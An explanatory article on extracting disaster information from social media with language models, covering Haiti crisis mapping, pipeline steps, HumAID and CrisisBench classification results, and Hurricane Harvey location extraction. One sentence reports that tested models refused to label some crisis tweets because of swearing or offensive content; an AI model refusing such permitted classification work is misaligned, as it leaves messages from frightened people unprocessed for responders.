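# Large language models for extracting disaster information and mapping crises from social media and news

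## How disaster reports become points on a map

Crisis mapping is the practice of collecting reports during a disaster and placing them on a map for responders or the public. Most of these reports are text, such as messages from people in the affected area, newspaper stories and bulletins from aid agencies. Mapping them requires working out what happened, where and when. In the first large projects, volunteers did this by hand. Researchers have since moved more and more of the work to software, most recently to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. These models can follow a written instruction and give the answer in a fixed format.

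### Mapping by hand in Haiti

A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti on January 12, 2010, and killed more than 230,000 people. Relief agencies' systems let their own teams share information but could not aggregate or prioritise what Haitians were reporting, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). Ushahidi, free mapping software that bloggers and programmers in Kenya had written to record the violence after the 2007 election there, offered a way to do this. A public Ushahidi map of Haiti was running within hours of the earthquake.

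Days later a coalition of companies and charities opened a phone number, 4636, to which anyone in Haiti could text a location and a need. Most of the messages were in Haitian Creole, but most of the responders spoke English. In *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response*, Meier and Munro (2010) describe how more than 1,000 volunteers, most of them from the Haitian diaspora, translated, categorized and mapped each message online. Within a week about a thousand messages a day were arriving. On average, responders in Haiti received the translated message and its location within ten minutes. A team at Tufts University, near Boston, selected the most urgent messages, refined their coordinates and added them to the public map.

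Finding the place was often the hard part. In the volunteers' chat room, one translator asked where Thomassin was. Another volunteer knew where to click and replied with exact coordinates, explaining that Google's map had no street names for that area. The chat logs from the first two weeks contain more than 200 exchanges of coordinates.

The volume of messages was harder to manage. Ushahidi's software had no efficient way to sort thousands of incoming texts or to let hundreds of volunteers work on them together, so another group wrote a separate tool for this. Then an organisation began sending bulletins from the same 4636 number, and each one drew hundreds of replies within minutes. Meier and Munro estimate that these replies outnumbered genuine messages by at least ten to one, and on the first day they delayed everything by hours.

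Social media increased the number of messages to read. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) reports a peak of 16,000 tweets a minute during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, about as many messages as the Haitian volunteers received in sixteen days. No group of volunteers could read at that rate, so crisis mappers began using the volunteers' decisions to train software to make the same decisions automatically.

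### One post from phone to map

The software has to do what the volunteers did, usually in a series of separate steps. An invented post can show what each step involves. Suppose that heavy rain has fallen on Kent, in the south-east of England, and someone writes:

> omg Mill rd bridge in Ashford under water since 6, 2 ppl stuck on roof of the chemist. nan in Canterbury says its dry there #kentfloods

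This is a fair specimen of noisy text, with slang, missing punctuation and an irrelevant relative.

The system must first collect the post. Usually an operator enters a list of keywords, and the platform delivers each new message that contains one of them. Here only the hashtag triggers the match, because the sentence itself never mentions a flood. The system would miss a neighbour's post that said "water coming up the stairs". The operator could instead request every post with coordinates inside a chosen area, but this produces a different and much smaller collection. Imran and colleagues put the share of crisis messages with machine-readable location at 2%.

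The next step is to filter out uninformative posts, because keyword searches also return prayers, jokes, and ads that use a popular hashtag. The Ashford post would pass this filter. In *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (2020), paid workers judged 482 of a random sample of 1,208 tweets (39.9%) to be informative.

The system then sorts the remaining messages by kind of information. *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages* (2016) uses a typical scheme, with categories for affected people, damaged infrastructure and utilities, donations and volunteering, warnings and advice, sympathy, and other useful information. The Ashford post belongs in the first two, but most classifiers assign only one category per message. If the classifier puts it under infrastructure, a rescue team checking the list of affected people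 will not see it. Such overlaps are common. When workers marked 1,010 informative tweets for *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, they found a need in 781 and an offer of supplies in 470, so at least 241 tweets contained both.

Toponym recognition is the step of finding toponyms, which are place names and other phrases that refer to places. It is part of named entity recognition, the general task of marking the names of people, organisations and places in a text. Programs commonly do this by tagging each word as the beginning of a place name, the continuation of one, or neither. In the invented post, a program should tag "Mill" as a beginning, "rd" and "bridge" as continuations, and "Ashford" and "Canterbury" as beginnings. The post also refers to a place as "the chemist" but doesn't name it.

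Geocoding links place names to coordinates or to a boundary on a map. The program looks up each name in a gazetteer, a database of place names and their coordinates. GeoNames, the most widely used, held 12,255,028 places in February 2022 (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *Location reference recognition from texts*). The lookup can fail because a name is missing from the gazetteer or listed in another form. For example, an entry for "Mill Road" will not match "Mill rd" unless someone has accounted for the abbreviation. It can also fail because a name is ambiguous. England has an Ashford in Kent, one in Surrey and one in Devon, and only the hashtag shows which one is flooded. Imran and colleagues give the examples of a fire in "Paris", a name that more than a dozen places share, and "Texas Hold 'em", a card game with a place name in its title. If the gazetteer lists the town but not the bridge,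 the program can only place the report at the centre of Ashford.

Coordinates alone do not make an event record, a structured entry for one occurrence with at least a hazard, a place and a time. The program still has to attach the event and the date. "Since 6" means something only in combination with the moment of posting, and if the post went up at nine in the evening it could mean either six o'clock. Imran and colleagues show how a report of 5 injured and 10 dead in Antofagasta, Chile, becomes two records, one for the injured and one for the dead. The Ashford post likewise yields two:

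- Flood; Mill Road bridge, Ashford, Kent; from 06:00 on the day of posting; bridge under water.
- Flood; near Mill Road bridge, Ashford, Kent; same morning; two people stranded on a roof.

Canterbury should get no pin, because the author mentions it only to report that it is dry. Ashford is an impacted location, meaning a place the author reports as hit. A program that puts a pin on every place name would wrongly show Canterbury as flooded.

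Hundreds of people may repost the message, and others will describe the same bridge in their own words, so a program has to merge both reposts and separate accounts of the same event. Reposts are easy to catch by comparing wording. *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* discarded tweets whose cosine similarity to another exceeded 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same word profile. It did this before any labelling, as many systems do to save work. A second witness who writes "couple on top of Boots by the river, ashford" shares almost no words with the first, so the program has to compare hazard, place and time. If it merges reports too readily, it will count two stranded families as one. Imran and colleagues advise keeping a count of the copies, since many people repost what they think is important.

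Last, the system displays the records, usually as pins on a map beside a timeline and a list of recent messages. Responders cannot tell that a pin at the centre of Ashford is less precise than a pin on the bridge unless the display marks the uncertainty. News stories and agency reports go through the same steps, although one article may yield a dozen records, and a retrospective collection such as Google's archive of floods can be processed more slowly.

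### From keyword rules to language models

The earliest automatic systems relied on rules and gazetteers. A rule might treat any capitalised words before "street" or "avenue" as a place, or any name after "near". During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, many Americans tweeted full postal addresses with their calls for rescue, and Hu and colleagues describe a program that found the zip code and searched backwards from it to the start of the address. Rules need no labelled examples, but someone has to write them, and they fail when people write carelessly or follow another country's conventions. Each new disaster also requires new keywords and often a new gazetteer, preferably one restricted to the affected region, so that a report from Ashford in Kent is not matched to another Ashford.

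Trained classifiers replaced hand-written rules. A person labels some messages, and the program learns which words and phrases go with each label. AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), a free platform, used this method during live emergencies. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) describes how the operator enters keywords, a crowd labels some of the incoming tweets, and the classifier trains on those labels and improves as more arrive. *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016) reports that the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office used AIDR after the Nepal earthquake and during Typhoon Hagupit.

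AIDR could start from as few as 200 labelled tweets. But because it relied on short runs of words, people had to retrain it for every new category and every new disaster, according to *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017). A classifier that has learned "rubble" and "aftershock" as signs of damage can't use them to recognise damage in messages about levees. Imran and colleagues found that training sets ranged from a few hundred examples to a few thousand, and that accuracy generally fell when researchers applied a model to a different crisis, or even to a later stage of the same one. Volunteers therefore had to label messages in the first hours of an emergency, when they had the least time. Good labels also take a lot of work. For *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, five workers judged each of 1,010 tweets on two questions,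 for a total of 10,100 judgments.

Named entity recognition went through the same change. Stanford NER and spaCy, two widely used packages, include pre-trained recognisers that a crisis mapper can use immediately. They do less well on tweets, where capitals and punctuation are unreliable. Hu and colleagues report a test on 2,878 disaster-related tweets in which recognisers retrained on such tweets did much better than the supplied versions.

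BERT, which Google released in 2018, reduced the need for labelled examples but did not eliminate it. Google first trained it to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text, which taught it much about which words occur in similar contexts. Crisis researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. A fine-tuned BERT can connect "under water" with "flooded" even if only one appeared in the labelled examples, which a classifier built on runs of words cannot do.

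Large language models can be prompted, which means the operator writes an instruction and the model writes the answer. The instruction might be to list each place that the author reports as flooded, with the time and the damage, and to leave out places that the author merely mentions. One request can cover sorting, toponym recognition and attaching the event and date. Prompting with only an instruction is called zero-shot, and adding a few worked examples makes it few-shot. Researchers can also fine-tune a large language model, but this again requires labelled examples, typically hundreds or thousands.

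In principle, prompting a language model suits a sudden disaster well, because the operator can switch from earthquakes to floods by editing a sentence in the prompt. Somebody still has to label a sample of messages from the new event to measure how often the answers are wrong. If a neighbourhood is missing from the map or gazetteer in use, as the area around Thomassin was from Google's map, the model's skill with language will not by itself supply the coordinates. Because a language model composes its answer, it can also make a new kind of error by naming a place that appears nowhere in the post. A tagger may mistake a surname for a town, but it can only mark words already in the post.

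### Scoring the result

To test any of these systems, people label a set of texts by hand and compare the output with their labels. Those texts are the reference set. Suppose that a text names 10 places and a system returns 8, of which 6 are right. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

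F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If a system returned only one place, and it was one of the 10 correct ones, its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, while an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55.

All three scores depend on what the testers accept as right. A program that marks "Ashford" in a post but places it in Surrey when the post means another Ashford has recognised the toponym but geocoded it wrongly. A pin in the town centre is correct to the nearest town but too imprecise for a boat crew. Rangaraj, Nadipalli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to 2024 in *Geolocating Social Media for Crisis Management*, as a baseline from before generative AI, and found that researchers defined both the goal and the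 spatial resolution inconsistently. An F1 of 0.80 is much harder to reach for street addresses than for countries, so scores at different resolutions are not directly comparable.

F1 also gives missed and invented places equal weight. Suppose a second system returns 14 places for the same text, 8 of them right. Its F1 is also 0.67, but it misses 2 places where the first system missed 4, and adds 6 wrong ones where the first added 2. These errors affect responders differently. A missed place leaves a blank on the map that looks the same as a place where nothing has happened, so the mistake may go unnoticed until another report comes in. An invented place can send a crew and a boat to a dry street while people wait elsewhere, but the crew will discover the mistake on arrival, if nobody has caught it earlier by checking the report. Large numbers of false reports also delay the true ones, as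 the stray replies did in Haiti. If fifty people are posting about the same bridge, a system can miss most of the posts and still map it. But if only one witness has posted about the two people on the chemist's roof, the system needs to catch that post, and a coordinator with boats to spare might well accept several false alarms to make sure it does.

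## Sorting tweets from 19 disasters by what they report

Researchers have often used the HumAID dataset to test how well language models sort posts by the kind of information they contain. It holds 77,196 English tweets from 19 earthquakes, hurricanes, wildfires and floods between 2016 and 2019.

Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) built the HumAID dataset from 24.9 million tweets that AIDR had collected by keyword. They kept English tweets that seemed to come from the affected area during the disaster. A classifier then removed tweets that looked irrelevant, and the team dropped near-duplicates and tweets shorter than three words. They sent 109,612 of the remaining 337,082 tweets to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

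At least three workers chose a category for each tweet, and the team kept the tweet only if two-thirds of the workers agreed. This removed about 30% of the tweets. HumAID therefore lacks the tweets that people found hardest to sort, which a live feed would include, so a model will probably make more mistakes in a real emergency than it does on this dataset.

| Category | What it covers | Tweets |
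|---|---|---|
| Rescue, volunteering or donation effort | Relief work, including transport to safety, medical aid and gifts of money | 21,278 |
| Other relevant information | Useful information that fits no other category | 12,144 |
| Sympathy and support | Prayers, thoughts and emotional support | 8,931 |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | Damage to buildings, roads, bridges, power lines or vehicles | 8,163 |
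| Injured or dead people | Casualties of the disaster | 7,321 |
| Not humanitarian | Nothing of use for humanitarian aid | 6,305 |
| Caution and advice | Warnings issued or lifted, guidance and tips | 5,404 |
| Displaced people and evacuations | People who have moved because of the disaster, even briefly | 4,036 |
| Requests or urgent needs | Needs such as food, water, clothing, money, medical supplies or blood | 2,619 |
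| Missing or found people | People missing or found because of the disaster | 435 |

The remaining 560 tweets are labeled "don't know or can't judge". Two tweets about Chenganoor, a town in the Indian state of Kerala that flooded in 2018, show the difference between a request and a relief effort. The request is for the prime minister to send more soldiers, while the relief effort tweet describes people handing out food, water, clothing and medicine.

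### Results by hazard and country

In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared six language models on HumAID, which Imran had helped to build. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The other three, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, are smaller models that anyone can download. The prompt listed the categories with their definitions and asked the model to name one. They tested each model with no examples and then with one, three, five and ten labelled tweets per category, except that ten would not fit in Llama-2's prompt.

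The test set has 15,160 tweets. Imran and colleagues dropped the category "other relevant information" because it mostly holds general remarks about the event. That category has 2,407 test tweets, so the scores are presumably based on the remaining 12,753, which fall into nine categories.

Most of these scores are macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores. The missing people category, with a few hundred tweets, therefore counts as much as the relief efforts category, with more than 20,000. Without examples, GPT-4o scored highest at 0.762 and labeled 80% of the tweets correctly. GPT-4 scored 0.750, GPT-3.5 0.661, Mistral 0.628, Llama-2 0.562 and Llama-3 0.534.

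Imran and colleagues compare these scores with 0.78 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that Alam and colleagues had fine-tuned on HumAID. This comparison is unfair because 0.78 is a weighted F1, in which common categories count for more, and RoBERTa had to sort tweets into all ten categories. Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*. They tested GPT-4o on ten of the disasters, kept the tenth category and averaged the macro F1 scores across disasters. GPT-4o scored 0.641 without any labelled tweets. BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets, scored 0.678 after training on 1,500 to 6,600 labelled tweets from the same disaster.

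The GPT models did best on earthquakes and worst on floods. For earthquakes, their macro F1 ranged from 0.63 (GPT-3.5 without examples) to 0.76 (GPT-4 with ten examples per category). For floods, it ranged from 0.55 (GPT-3.5 without examples) to 0.70 (GPT-4o with one example per category). Mistral, the best of the open models, peaked at 0.62 on earthquakes and did about as well on hurricanes. The Llama models sometimes did far worse, with a low of 0.27 on the 2017 floods in Sri Lanka.

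The human workers also had trouble with the flood tweets. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.47 and 0.52 for the four floods and between 0.55 and 0.65 for the five earthquakes. A model can hardly match labels consistently if people don't. Ativo and colleagues suspect that the mix of categories matters too. In the Kerala floods, 53.8% of the training tweets concern relief efforts, which leaves few tweets in the rare categories that macro F1 weights equally. Kerala also supplies 1,582 of the 2,214 flood tweets in the test set, so the result for floods is largely a result for Kerala and doesn't show that floods in general are harder to read about. The Sri Lankan test set has only three tweets about damage, so one mistake among them noticeably changes the score.

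Imran and colleagues also compared eleven disasters in the United States, Canada and New Zealand with eight in countries where English is not the main language. All six models did better on the first group. But HumAID contains only English tweets, so this comparison does not test how well the models read Spanish or Malayalam. The gap seems to be small for the best model. GPT-4o without examples scored 0.76 on the second group, about the same as on all tweets. Kerala and Cyclone Idai, which hit southern Africa in 2019, make up 57% of the second group's test tweets, and tweets about relief efforts dominate both. The difference between countries may therefore come partly from the same imbalance as the difference between hazards.

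### Requests filed as relief efforts

Imran and colleagues give conflicting figures for requests for help, the category in which a mistake can leave someone without rescue. In their introduction, they report an F1 below 0.60 for every GPT model. In their results, they report that GPT-4o scores below 0.75 except when given five or ten examples. The scores in their appendix are higher still, with GPT-4o at 0.70 without examples and 0.85 with ten, and only GPT-3.5 with examples falling below 0.60.

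The appendix conflicts with the main results, so it does not settle the matter. In the appendix, GPT-4o's scores on the nine categories average 0.86 when it is given no examples. That average should nearly equal its overall score, which is 0.762 in the main results. The test by Ativo and colleagues supports a lower figure. They measured 0.526 for GPT-4o on requests, although their version of the task had an extra category where requests could be misclassified.

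GPT-4o misclassified 24% of the 521 requests in the test set, about 125 tweets, as rescue, volunteering or donation effort. Imran and colleagues read a sample of these tweets and found that the model had often classified general calls for volunteers and donations as reports of volunteering already under way. Mistral made the same mistake.

The category includes appeals for money, so not all of the misfiled requests came from people in danger. In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether 1,651 of HumAID's requests included six details a responder would want, such as the place, the thing needed and the number of people. In an earlier trial, the model's judgments had matched one researcher's in 356 of 360 cases. It found at most one of the details in 1,047 tweets, four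 in only 18, and more than four in none. Most of the misfiled requests probably gave a rescue team little to act on, but the 24% figure doesn't indicate how many were urgent.

Training a model on the task does not remove the confusion. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 53,531 HumAID tweets, and the model still labeled 130 of the 521 requests (25%) as relief efforts. The workers labeled one tweet, "We urgently need food and water. Red Cross is coming to help," as a request, while both the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 classified it as a relief effort. Both labels are defensible because the tweet contains a need and an offer, but Alam and colleagues had allowed only one label per tweet to save work.

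Han and colleagues conclude that the categories are ambiguous and that a stronger model would not help much. They cite GPT-4's results on a sample of tweets that their own model had misclassified. Among tweets that workers had labelled as requests but the model had labelled as relief efforts, GPT-4 agreed with the workers only 27% of the time. This is limited evidence because one language model had already misread these tweets, and another may misread them for the same reason. Han and colleagues did not ask a new group of people to label the tweets, and such a group might have agreed with the original workers.

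Small models also make the opposite mistake and label too many tweets as requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B found 68% of the requests, but only 10% of the tweets it marked as requests were requests. On the test set, someone would have to read about 3,500 tweets to find 356 requests. Molek and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested seven models small enough to run on a laptop. Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.09.

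The tests agree that reports of casualties are much easier to recognise than requests:

| Test | Model | F1, injured or dead people | F1, requests or urgent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues (appendix) | GPT-4o, no examples, nine categories | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Ativo and colleagues | GPT-4o, no examples | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Molek and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, no examples | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, similar tweets as examples | 0.82 | 0.34 |
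| Han and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Casualty reports tend to contain numbers and a few distinctive words, such as "killed". Requests have no such fixed vocabulary, and many of the words they use also appear in announcements of aid.

### CrisisBench and the trouble with merged labels

CrisisBench, another large collection, shows how much a low score can depend on the labels. It merges eight older datasets, with over 166,000 tweets that people had labelled as informative or not and over 141,000 that they had sorted into categories (Linardos, Drakaki and Tzionas, 2025, *Utilizing LLMs and ML Algorithms in Disaster-Related Social Media Content*). The older datasets used different categories, so CrisisBench's creators mapped similar labels onto a shared list. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) points out that this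 makes models easier to compare but loses some distinctions.

McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tweets from the 19 disasters without giving them examples. They used a single prompt to ask whether a tweet was informative and to have the model rank 16 categories by how well they fitted the tweet.

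All three models were good at judging whether a tweet was informative, with F1 scores for informative tweets between 0.84 and 0.86. GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 0.828, against 0.883 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same collection. The three models did much worse at sorting tweets into categories, with macro F1 between 0.44 and 0.49 on CrisisLexT26, one of the largest of the older datasets.

McDaniel and colleagues trace part of the drop to the merger. One of the older datasets defines infrastructure damage as destruction or the loss of utilities, while another also includes the restoration of utilities. Personal updates are a worse problem because CrisisLexT26 puts them under "affected individual", while CrisisBench has a separate category for them. A model can choose correctly between the two only by guessing which dataset the tweet came from. A classifier trained on CrisisBench can learn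 these inconsistencies, but a prompted model has only the definitions.

To check this, the team relabelled 75 tweets for each of three categories without knowing the dataset's labels or Claude's. For "affected individual", Claude's answers matched the original labels on 13% of the tweets and the new labels on 76%, while the original labels matched the new ones on 29%. For "caution and advice", the new labels matched the original labels more often (61%) than Claude's answers (48%), so Claude was wrong more often than the original labels in that category.

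These percentages exaggerate the problem for the collection as a whole. The team drew the tweets from those that either the dataset or the model had put in the category, so the sample includes many disagreements between the two. They also judged each tweet by the definitions in the prompt, which Claude had seen and the original workers had not. Still, people looked at the tweets again in this test, unlike in the GPT-4 check by Han and colleagues.

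About ten tweets per model never got a label, too few to affect the scores. The models refused some because of swearing, hate speech or pornographic content, and treated others as part of the instructions. But frightened people swear, so a live system needs a rule for passing refused posts to a human reader.

### Typos, hashtags and length

Imran and colleagues warn in their abstract that typos make language models vulnerable, and they list typos among the significant problems in their conclusion, but their figures support this only weakly. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a tweet changes the odds of a correct label when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Each additional typo, hashtag or character multiplies the odds by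 e^b, where b is the coefficient for that feature.

For GPT-4o, the coefficient for typos is −0.058, so each typo is associated with about 6% lower odds of a correct answer. For a model that is right 80% of the time, that would lower accuracy to about 79%. The p-value is 0.077, above the usual 5% threshold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from an 11% drop in the odds to a rise of about 1%. Mistral's coefficient is −0.046, with a p-value of 0.113. Typos may slightly reduce accuracy, but these data do not establish that they do. The same is true of special characters, which the conclusion also lists.

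Tweet length has a clearer effect. GPT-4o's coefficient is −0.0017 per character, or −0.17 per 100 characters. Since e^−0.17 is about 0.84, 100 extra characters lower the odds by about 16%, which would reduce a probability of 80% to about 77%. For Mistral, the same increase lowers the odds by about 31%. Both results are highly significant.

Length itself may not be the cause, though. Twitter began raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in September 2017, and the tweets in HumAID became longer as a result. They average 14 to 16 words or symbols in the disasters of 2016 and 2017, and 23 to 28 in those of 2018 and 2019. Long tweets therefore come mostly from the later disasters, including Kerala and Idai, and the regression doesn't control for the disaster or the category. A long tweet can also contain both a report of a damaged road and a plea for water, but the workers could give it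 only one label.

Each additional hashtag went with about 3% higher odds of a correct label for both models. Imran and colleagues call this effect insignificant for GPT-4o, but they list a p-value of 0.032. The GPT models made more mistakes when a hashtag was in the middle of a tweet, perhaps because it interrupts the sentence, but hashtags at the end did not increase mistakes. Each mention of another account went with about 7% higher odds for Mistral but had no clear effect on GPT-4o. Emojis had no significant effect on either model.

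A direct test would add misspellings and slang to tweets that a model sorts correctly and count how many labels change. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on disaster posts. *Monitoring Critical Infrastructure Facilities During Disasters Using Large Language Models* (2024) used tweets written by Llama-2, which had no typos or slang, and acknowledges that this left the question open. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) used such a method, adding typos, informal wording and irregular punctuation to between 10% and 100% of a text, but it studied AI models that judge other texts.

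### Examples, training and newer models

Adding examples to the prompt did little to help the models that Imran and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.762 with no examples to 0.737 with ten per category. GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.661 to 0.699 with one example, then fell with more. Llama-3 and Mistral did worse with examples, dropping to 0.457 and 0.521 with ten. Imran and colleagues suggest that tweets within a category vary too much for a few examples to represent them, and that the smaller models may handle longer prompts poorly.

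Han and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on how the examples are chosen. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 42% of the tweets correctly without examples, 33% with hand-picked ones, and 51% with a fixed random selection that covered the categories. Accuracy reached 64% when the examples were the labelled tweets most similar to each new one. Fine-tuning on a single graphics card raised it to 80%. Sánchez, Abeliuk and Poblete (2025), in *Large Language Models in Crisis Informatics for Zero and Few-Shot Classification*, also report that fine-tuning brings open models close to conventional classifiers.

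The 64% and 80% figures would be hard to repeat in the first hours of a new disaster, because Han and colleagues took their training, example and test tweets from the same 19 disasters. So when the model sorted test tweets about Hurricane Harvey, it had already been trained on thousands of labelled tweets about that hurricane.

Ativo and colleagues tested a cheaper method for disasters with very few labelled tweets. They took five labelled tweets per category, had GPT-4o label several thousand more, and trained two small BERTweet models on the result. Macro F1 was 0.608, compared with 0.423 for BERTweet trained on the human labels alone. GPT-4o scored higher by itself, at 0.641, but a small model can sort a heavy stream of posts quickly and without a fee for each one. Ativo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $36 per disaster.

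Newer models have not clearly improved the results. Ativo and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and both scored lower than GPT-4o. Scores ranged only from 0.601 to 0.613 across three versions of the prompt, from bare definitions to detailed descriptions. If many of the labels are arbitrary, a model that reads tweets more accurately may not match more of them. GPT-5.1 is the newest large model in any of these tests, and it is more than a year old. The more recent comparison by Molek and colleagues covers only small models, and the best of them, Qwen3 8B, scored lower on requests than GPT-4o.

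## Locating calls for help from Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, Texas, in late August 2017 and put more than a dozen emergency call centres out of action. Many people who could not get through to 911 asked for rescue on Twitter and Facebook. Software that classifies posts can identify some of these requests, but boat crews also need to know which house to go to.

Much of the research on this problem uses a single collection of 7,041,866 tweets, which the University of North Texas Libraries gathered between August 18 and September 22, 2017, by searching for hashtags and phrases such as "Hurricane Harvey". Only 7,540 of them, about 0.1%, have coordinates. Those coordinates show where the user was, which may not be where help is needed, as when someone in Dallas posts an address for a grandmother in Houston. For most requests, the location has to come from the text or an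 attached picture.

### Addresses, junctions and exits

Two invented posts show why the words are difficult:

> need boat asap 4410 Larkmoor Ln apt 6 Houston TX, my aunt is 81 & water is up to her bed #harvey

> 3 of us in a white truck on hwy 90 btwn the Tarrow Rd exit & the feed store, cant get out

In the first post, the location is everything from "4410" to "TX". Ordinary named entity recognition looks for individual names, so it would typically return "Larkmoor Ln", "Houston" and "TX" as three separate places and drop the house number. A geocoder would then put one pin halfway along the lane, one in downtown Houston and one in the middle of Texas. In the second post, named entity recognition would probably miss both the highway and the exit. The truck is somewhere on a stretch of road, which should be mapped as a line, and no gazetteer has an entry for that stretch.

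For *How Do People Describe Locations During a Natural Disaster*, Hu and Wang (2021) searched the collection for about 70 words such as "street", "park" and "bridge", which left 15,834 tweets. They drew 1,000 of these at random, leaving out retweets and replacing any tweet without a specific location, and marked every location by hand. They found ten types of location. Hu later added road segments as an eleventh, having first counted them as exits or junctions.

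| Type | Example | Tweets out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| City, town or state | Rockport, TX | 644 |
| Street | Ingram Rd. | 571 |
| House number address | 812 Wood Ln, 77828 | 257 |
| Other human-made feature | Buffalo Bayou Park | 219 |
| Junction of roads or rivers | Clay Rd & Queenston | 109 |
| Natural feature | San Jacinto River | 77 |
| Highway | I-10 | 68 |
| Local organisation | Cypress Ridge High School | 60 |
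| Highway exit | I-10 exit 61 | 8 |
| Several areas together | Pasadena/Deer Park | 6 |
| Road segment | I-45 between Cypress Hill & Huffmeister exits | not counted separately |

City and state names are the commonest type, but a crew can do little with "Houston".

Hu and Wang then ran Stanford NER and spaCy on the tweets in six configurations. The best configuration found 44% of the locations. The programs found none of the highway exits and often missed names with numbers in them, such as "26th St" and "I-10". Hu and Wang left addresses and junctions out of the scores for each type of location because these programs cannot return a location made up of several names.

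The type of location also affects how to place it on the map. A geocoder can estimate where a house number falls along its street and look up a church in a gazetteer. For a junction, it has to find where the two roads cross. A program that looks up every location by name will misplace many of them.

### Twenty-two examples in a prompt

Yingjie Hu's group at the University at Buffalo then tried GPT models on the same tweets. *Geo-knowledge-guided GPT models improve the extraction of location descriptions* (Hu, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that describes the task and gives 22 example tweets, two for each of the eleven types of location description. Each tweet is followed by the question of which parts describe a location and the correct answer, which gives a code for the type and the complete wording, such as "C1: 812 Wood Ln, 77828". The new tweet comes last, and the model continues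 the pattern. Hu and colleagues call the types and their examples "geo-knowledge".

The researchers tested the prompt on the other 978 tweets. An answer counted as right only if it matched the hand-marked wording exactly, because a partial address can send a crew to the wrong end of a street. They compared the prompt with nine other methods: four GPT models given the question without examples, two versions each of Stanford NER and spaCy, and a BERT model fine-tuned on the same 22 tweets. The "broad" versions of Stanford NER and spaCy also count organisations as locations, which brings in churches and schools that served as shelters.

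| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 22 examples | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.695 |
| GPT-3, 22 examples | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.693 |
| ChatGPT, 22 examples | 0.633 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| GPT-2, 11 examples | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.391 |
| Stanford NER, broad | 0.564 | 0.440 | 0.495 |
| Stanford NER, narrow | 0.621 | 0.402 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.404 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.416 | 0.370 | 0.392 |
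| spaCy, broad | 0.352 | 0.340 | 0.346 |
| spaCy, narrow | 0.643 | 0.224 | 0.332 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 22 tweets | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.185 |
| GPT-2, no examples | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

With the examples, GPT-4's F1 was about 40% higher than that of the best ready-made recogniser and 76% higher than its own score without them. Hu and colleagues conclude that geo-knowledge is indispensable, but their experiment cannot separate its benefit from that of having any examples at all. Without examples, the prompt did not specify that a street, town and zip code should be labelled as one location, and almost any 22 labelled tweets would have shown some of these conventions. A control prompt with 22 examples of cities and streets only would have separated the two effects. Replacing the examples with 22 other real tweets raised F1 by 0.023, and replacing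 them with 22 invented ones raised it by 0.008, so the particular tweets seem to matter little.

The comparison with BERT shows only that 22 tweets are too few to fine-tune it. Hu and colleagues accept that a recogniser retrained on a large labelled set could match GPT-4. The prompt's advantage is that someone can write it in an afternoon.

Two features of the test probably raised the scores. Hu and Wang had worked out the types by reading these same tweets, so the prompt fitted the test unusually well. Every test tweet also contains a location, whereas many tweets in a live feed contain none, and a model could invent one for them.

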